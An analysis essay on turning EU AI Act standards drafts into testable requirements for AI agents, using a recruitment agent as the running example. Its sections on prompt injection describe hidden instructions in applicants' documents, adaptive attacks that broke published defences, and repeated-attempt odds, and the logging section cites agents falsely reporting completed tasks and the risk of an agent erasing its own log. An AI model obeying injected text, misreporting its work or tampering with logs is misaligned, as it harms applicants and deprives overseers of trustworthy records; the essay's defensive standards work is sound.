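A better rule would require the provider to show that the agent's true failure rate is below the limit. With a limit of 5%, 95% confidence and 1,000 independent runs, the agent could fail at most 38 times. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would pass less than once in 20 attempts, while one with a rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time. Running more tests would reduce the risk that a good product fails, so providers would have a reason to test more.

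The third option lets the provider choose both the test and the limit but standardises how the provider reports the result. The recruitment agent's manual would have to state that the agent failed 5 of 200 runs, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 5.7% for the failure rate, instead of "97.5% successful". It would also list the model version, the tools, the kinds of vacancy and the number of earlier attempts. Few developers do this unprompted. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare results.

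| Option | Determinate | Valid | Demanding | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Yes, with fixed settings and grader | Only for uses that resemble its tasks | Yes, at first | No |
| Required method, threshold set by use | Yes, once someone other than the provider has set the threshold and the decision rule | Yes, if the tasks are fresh and representative | Depends on the threshold | Mostly, since laboratories can replace the tasks |
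| Rules for reporting uncertainty | Yes | Shows how strong the evidence is, not how good the agent is | Hardly, because a poor agent passes if its provider admits the result | Yes |

The required method is the only one of the three that could pass all four tests, but it depends on people outside the provider to set the threshold. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that link to documents for each field, with a repository of recommended tests that the European standards organisations would keep up to date. The Joint Research Centre prefers a few general standards and would add specific ones only where strictly necessary. They seem necessary for agents, because the acceptable response to a failed tool is different in recruitment than in an emergency call centre.

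Because the repository would contain only recommendations, the cited standard would have to require fresh tasks, a minimum number of independent runs and a decision rule like the one above. The repository could then supply the disturbances and tasks for each use. The AI Act provides for sandboxes, in which national authorities supervise tests of new systems. JTC 21 could ask for pilot tests in these sandboxes to find out whether the method works before making it binding.

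JTC 21 could add the reporting rules to prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 first, because they don't require agreement on how much error is acceptable. Article 15 already requires a declaration of accuracy, and including a margin of error would make that declaration much easier to challenge. An employer comparing two recruitment agents could see that one accuracy claim was based on 200 runs and the other on 5,000, and a market surveillance authority could repeat either test.

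## Can an agent's permissions, security and logs be made testable?

Requirements on the software around a model are often easier to test than requirements on the model's behaviour. For example, a laboratory needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a recruitment agent discloses health data in fewer than one run in 1,000. An assessor can check that the agent cannot open the health records at all by requesting them with the agent's credentials and seeing whether the database refuses. But an agent can also do harm with permissions that its job requires, and testing for that harm raises the same difficulties as testing behaviour.

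### An email agent that cannot delete

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access needed for its task. Nannini and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that summarises a user's emails. Its provider could write "Do not delete messages" in the agent's instructions. The model will usually comply, but it may misinterpret the instruction, or text in one of the emails may override it. The provider could instead connect the agent to the mailbox through a read-only interface, which gives the model no function to call for deleting messages.

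To test an instruction not to delete messages, the assessor has to give the agent many tasks in which deleting a message might seem useful, and count the deletions. Even if the agent deletes nothing, the result holds only for similar tasks and only for the model tested.

To test the interface, the assessor lists everything the mail service can do, say 40 operations, and tries each one with the agent's credentials. If only the three operations for reading messages work, the agent passes. Two assessors would reach the same verdict, and it would still hold if the model changed but the credentials did not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, accordingly counts least privilege among the "established, deterministic" controls that companies can apply to agents.

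The assessor has to test what the agent's credentials permit, not just read the list of tools given to the model. If the listed tools can only read data but the access key also permits deletion, the list is the only safeguard against deletion.

General-purpose tools are harder to assess because nobody can list everything an agent might do with them. An agent with a web browser can buy a ticket, submit a form or post a comment, and an agent with a code-execution tool can run any code the model writes.

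Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. A summariser that can only read email has few ways to send what it reads to outsiders, but it may gain one if the provider adds a browser. A standard could require the provider to list the private data an agent can read, the outside text it processes and every way it can send information. An assessor could check that list against the agent's credentials.

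Nannini and colleagues would go further and give the agent credentials only for the action it is about to take. The assessor can also test this easily by trying to reuse the credentials a minute later.

### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its provider's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to that text to change what the system does. The draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 (May 2026 edition, as listed by iTeh Standards) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker enters the instructions into the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker places them in a document, web page or other material that the system processes later.

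Indirect injection is the greater concern for agents because they read so much text that their users did not write. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. Models cannot reliably separate a provider's instructions from text that an agent has retrieved. Fogel contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

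The recruitment agent reads 400 applications from strangers, and any of them could contain such instructions. It also has to send email, so its provider cannot simply remove that permission as in the case of the summariser. The provider can only narrow it:

| Permission | What an assessor can verify | Misuse that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read applications for the current vacancy | The database refuses requests for other files | An application influences how the agent ranks other applicants |
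| Email applicants for this vacancy | The mail server rejects all other addresses | The wrong applicant receives a rejection |
| Use three approved templates | The mail server rejects any other text | The agent chooses the wrong template |
| Send one decision per applicant | The server blocks a second decision | The only decision is wrong |

With these limits, an injected instruction could not make the agent email one applicant's medical history to another. It could still make the agent invite an unsuitable candidate or reject a good one, because inviting and rejecting candidates are part of its job. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues that found existing defences do not prevent this kind of misuse of permitted access.

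Information-flow control, a stricter method, addresses part of the problem. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by its origin and restricts what untrusted data can affect. In the recruitment agent, the recruiter's instructions would count as trusted and the applications as untrusted. The software could let an application affect that applicant's score but not anyone else's score or the address on an email. An assessor could test these rules almost as easily as access rights. But the applicant's score has to depend on the application, so the method can't guarantee the score is fair.

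### How well do defences work?

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of the material they read contains injected instructions. It measures how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes. Both figures matter because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing to read anything, which would make it useless.

ai-era.pages.dev's *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026* (2026), an anonymous digest, reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo by more than 90%. Meta's own 2025 paper gives a fall from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the share of tasks completed dropped from about 48% to 43%. The digest also reports no successful injections against FIDES, a Microsoft research system that uses information-flow control. CaMeL, a related design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, completed 77% of the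 tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

These results show that defences can help a great deal with moderate drawbacks, but a fixed set of attacks is a weak test. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a public competition that Zou and colleagues described the same year, participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date, but tests still need to include attackers who adapt.

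Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is higher if attackers learn from their failures, and they can reuse any attack that works. A low average success rate for attacks is therefore less reassuring than an equally low rate of accidental errors.

Defences can also harm innocent people. According to ai-era.pages.dev, LlamaFirewall's detector finds 97.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. At that rate, it would flag about four of 400 honest applicants. If the agent rejected every flagged applicant, the detector would cause wrongful rejections. A standard could require the agent to pass flagged applications to a recruiter instead.

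To make attack tests comparable, a standard would have to specify what the testers know about the defence, how long they have and how many attempts they may make. Even then, a skilled team may break an agent that a weaker team has passed. JTC 21 could reduce this problem by setting different requirements for different outcomes. For anything the permissions should make impossible, such as an email to someone who is not an applicant, a single successful attack would fail the product. For manipulated rankings, the provider would have to report the rate of successful attacks, how long the testers had and what they knew.

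### What the cybersecurity draft requires

JTC 21's draft, prEN 18282, entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026, although Luxembourg's July list still described it as under development. The German enquiry closed on 15 July, according to DIN. iTeh Standards gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, which would leave the Commission almost 11 months to cite it before the duties for recruitment begin.

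The draft supports Article 15(5) of the Act, which requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Nannini and colleagues cite Article 15(4) for cybersecurity, but in the final Act that paragraph covers resilience to errors and faults.

The draft takes the provider through a sequence of steps. The provider describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and determines which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft covers five kinds of problem:

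- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the model or its pre-trained components;
- adversarial inputs designed to cause mistakes;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model itself.

For each of these problems, the draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. These headings come directly from Article 15(5), which does not mention prompt injection. The draft defines prompt injection and has a section on threats to generative AI, but that section is less than two pages long and does not have these headings. The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than the Act does and includes data that a system retrieves during use, so the definition could cover false information planted in an agent's memory.

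A clause on testing covers red-team exercises, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and the events in the system's life that trigger tests. An attack test for agents would need this framework. But the part on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which is hardly enough to set separate pass marks for different attacks and uses. The scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but assessors could easily disagree about what is attainable.

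Permissions may go uncovered because the draft addresses only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other rules. Access rights to a mailbox are a conventional control, even when an AI agent holds them. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January version, considered privilege management the most important part of the standard's scope for agents, but no heading in the May draft mentions permissions, access rights or tools. The draft also defines cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties, so if the summariser deletes a mailbox by mistake, that falls under risk management.

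The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, could fill some of this gap. ETSI, a European standards organisation, is writing 17 standards under it for products such as browsers and firewalls. But an agent's permissions depend on its task, so JTC 21 would do better to put the rule in its own text. One sentence could be enough: "The provider shall list every operation the system needs, and the system's credentials shall permit no others." Assessors could still disagree about whether an operation is needed, but they could easily check whether the credentials match the list.

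### Guidance, a baseline and a list of threats

Three other documents on AI security are already available, but only one is a standard with requirements.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, on 14 October 2026. It belongs to the security committee, SC 27, although Nannini and colleagues list it among SC 42's documents. According to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page on each. The standard explains how to detect and reduce these threats. Nannini and colleagues point out that it is guidance and contains no testable requirements, so it cannot be used to pass or fail an agent.

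SIST's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), the Slovenian edition of ETSI's EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, wrote the guide to implementing that code, which is now part of ETSI's baseline. The British code required developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to log system and user actions. An assessor could check both on an agent. But the Commission has not cited EN 304 223 for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

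OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory. According to Nannini and colleagues, the most frequently reported threats were tool misuse and privilege escalation, in which an agent gains access it should not have. OWASP wrote the list to help people secure agents, not to certify products, so it has no pass marks.

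| Document | Status | Can an assessor check an agent against it? |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026 | Partly: tests and records, but pass marks are doubtful |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | No, it is guidance |
| EN 304 223 | Published | Yes, at a basic level |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Published December 2025 | No, but it suggests what to test |

Nannini and colleagues say that OWASP's list came too late to influence the drafting of prEN 18282. JTC 21 could still use it when it revises the draft after the enquiry, for example by requiring at least one test for each threat on the list that applies to the agent. Since OWASP can change its list at any time, the standard would have to refer to a particular edition.

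### What should a log contain?

Even a well-restricted agent can make a wrong decision, and then someone has to find out what happened. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically for this purpose. A useful entry for the recruitment agent might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and step | 14 March, 10:02:17, step 212 |
| Tool call | Send the rejection template to applicant 117 |
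| Authority | Employer's standing permission for vacancy 52, no individual approval |
| Data used | Application 117, job description of 1 March, memory entry 9 |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message |
| Version | Identifiers for the model, instructions and list of tools |

Without the authority field, an investigator could not tell whether a recruiter ordered the rejection or the agent decided on its own. The data field would show that memory entry 9 played a part, which could be the first sign of behavioural drift. The result should come from the mail server, not the model. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

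The international draft on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, contains some of these fields. In the November 2025 version listed by iTeh Standards, a log entry can include a time, source, event type, content and severity. The word "can" means that this passage imposes no duty. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a separate clause on what to record covers error codes, failed operations, retries, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. These records suit a crashed calendar better than a wrongful rejection, which produces no error message. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends records that would help more with a wrongful rejection, including the input, the model version, the output and any action that a filter blocked.

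ISO/IEC 24970 also contains real requirements. Logs must represent events accurately, and the provider's technical documentation must justify which events it logs and specify what the system does when the log's memory is full. The provider chooses the events based on risk, so a provider that considered rejection emails low-risk could omit them if it justified that choice in writing. DIN still lists the standard as a final draft.

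The European logging draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international ISO draft and relates it to the Act. Smith describes this division of labour as deliberate. The European draft entered enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date.

The draft's definition of traceability is close to testable. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs alone to verify that the system operated as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The draft also has a heading for events that may indicate a substantial modification. Both would help with an agent that changes after its assessment.

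The draft's examples of events are less suitable for agents. They include temperature readings, a device switching off, processor use and changes in accuracy, but not an agent calling a tool. The list is open, so a provider could add tool calls, but JTC 21 should require providers to log every tool call that changes something outside the agent. This would include every email sent, booking made and database updated, but not every sentence the model generates.

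### Testing a log by replay

An assessor could test the log for completeness with a known task. The drafts do not seem to prescribe such a procedure, but it could work as follows:

1. The assessor sets up a test vacancy with 20 applications, and a mail server, calendar and database that keep their own records.
2. The agent handles the vacancy. During the run, the assessor switches off the calendar for five minutes and changes one of the agent's decisions.
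3. The assessor compares the agent's log with the tools' records. Every recorded action must have a log entry, and every logged action must have taken place.
4. A colleague who sees only the log answers fixed questions, such as who received a rejection, on what data and under whose authority.

Suppose the tools recorded 250 requests and the log contains 244 of them. The log is 97.6% complete, but the six missing requests may all date from the calendar failure, when the log mattered most. The standard should therefore require the log to match the tools' records completely for actions with outside effects, and require testers to repeat the test under heavy load.

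If the log contains the model's outputs and the tools' replies, the assessor can check it by feeding them back into the surrounding software without using the model. Running the agent again wouldn't check the log, because the agent may act differently. During the replay, the software should attempt the same actions in the same order as in the original run. If it attempts a different action, the log probably lacks something that affected the original run, such as a memory entry or a setting. Replay would work even after the developer had withdrawn the model. It would show what the agent did, but not why the model chose one nurse over another.

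Storing all this conflicts with privacy, since the log would contain much of what 400 people wrote about themselves. The provider could store a reference to each application instead of a copy, but then someone has to keep the original unchanged for as long as the log is kept.

The Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. Under prEN 18229-1, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, companies must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. This suits rejection emails, which can't be unsent, but an applicant may discover a wrongful rejection years later or never. The rule would be much easier to check if JTC 21 set a minimum period for each use, for example the time limit for discrimination claims plus a few months.

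The log also needs protection from the agent. If an agent can edit its own log, an injected instruction or an ordinary error could make it erase the evidence. The provider should store the log where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. An assessor can test this the same way as the summariser's access to the mailbox, by trying to delete an entry with the agent's credentials.
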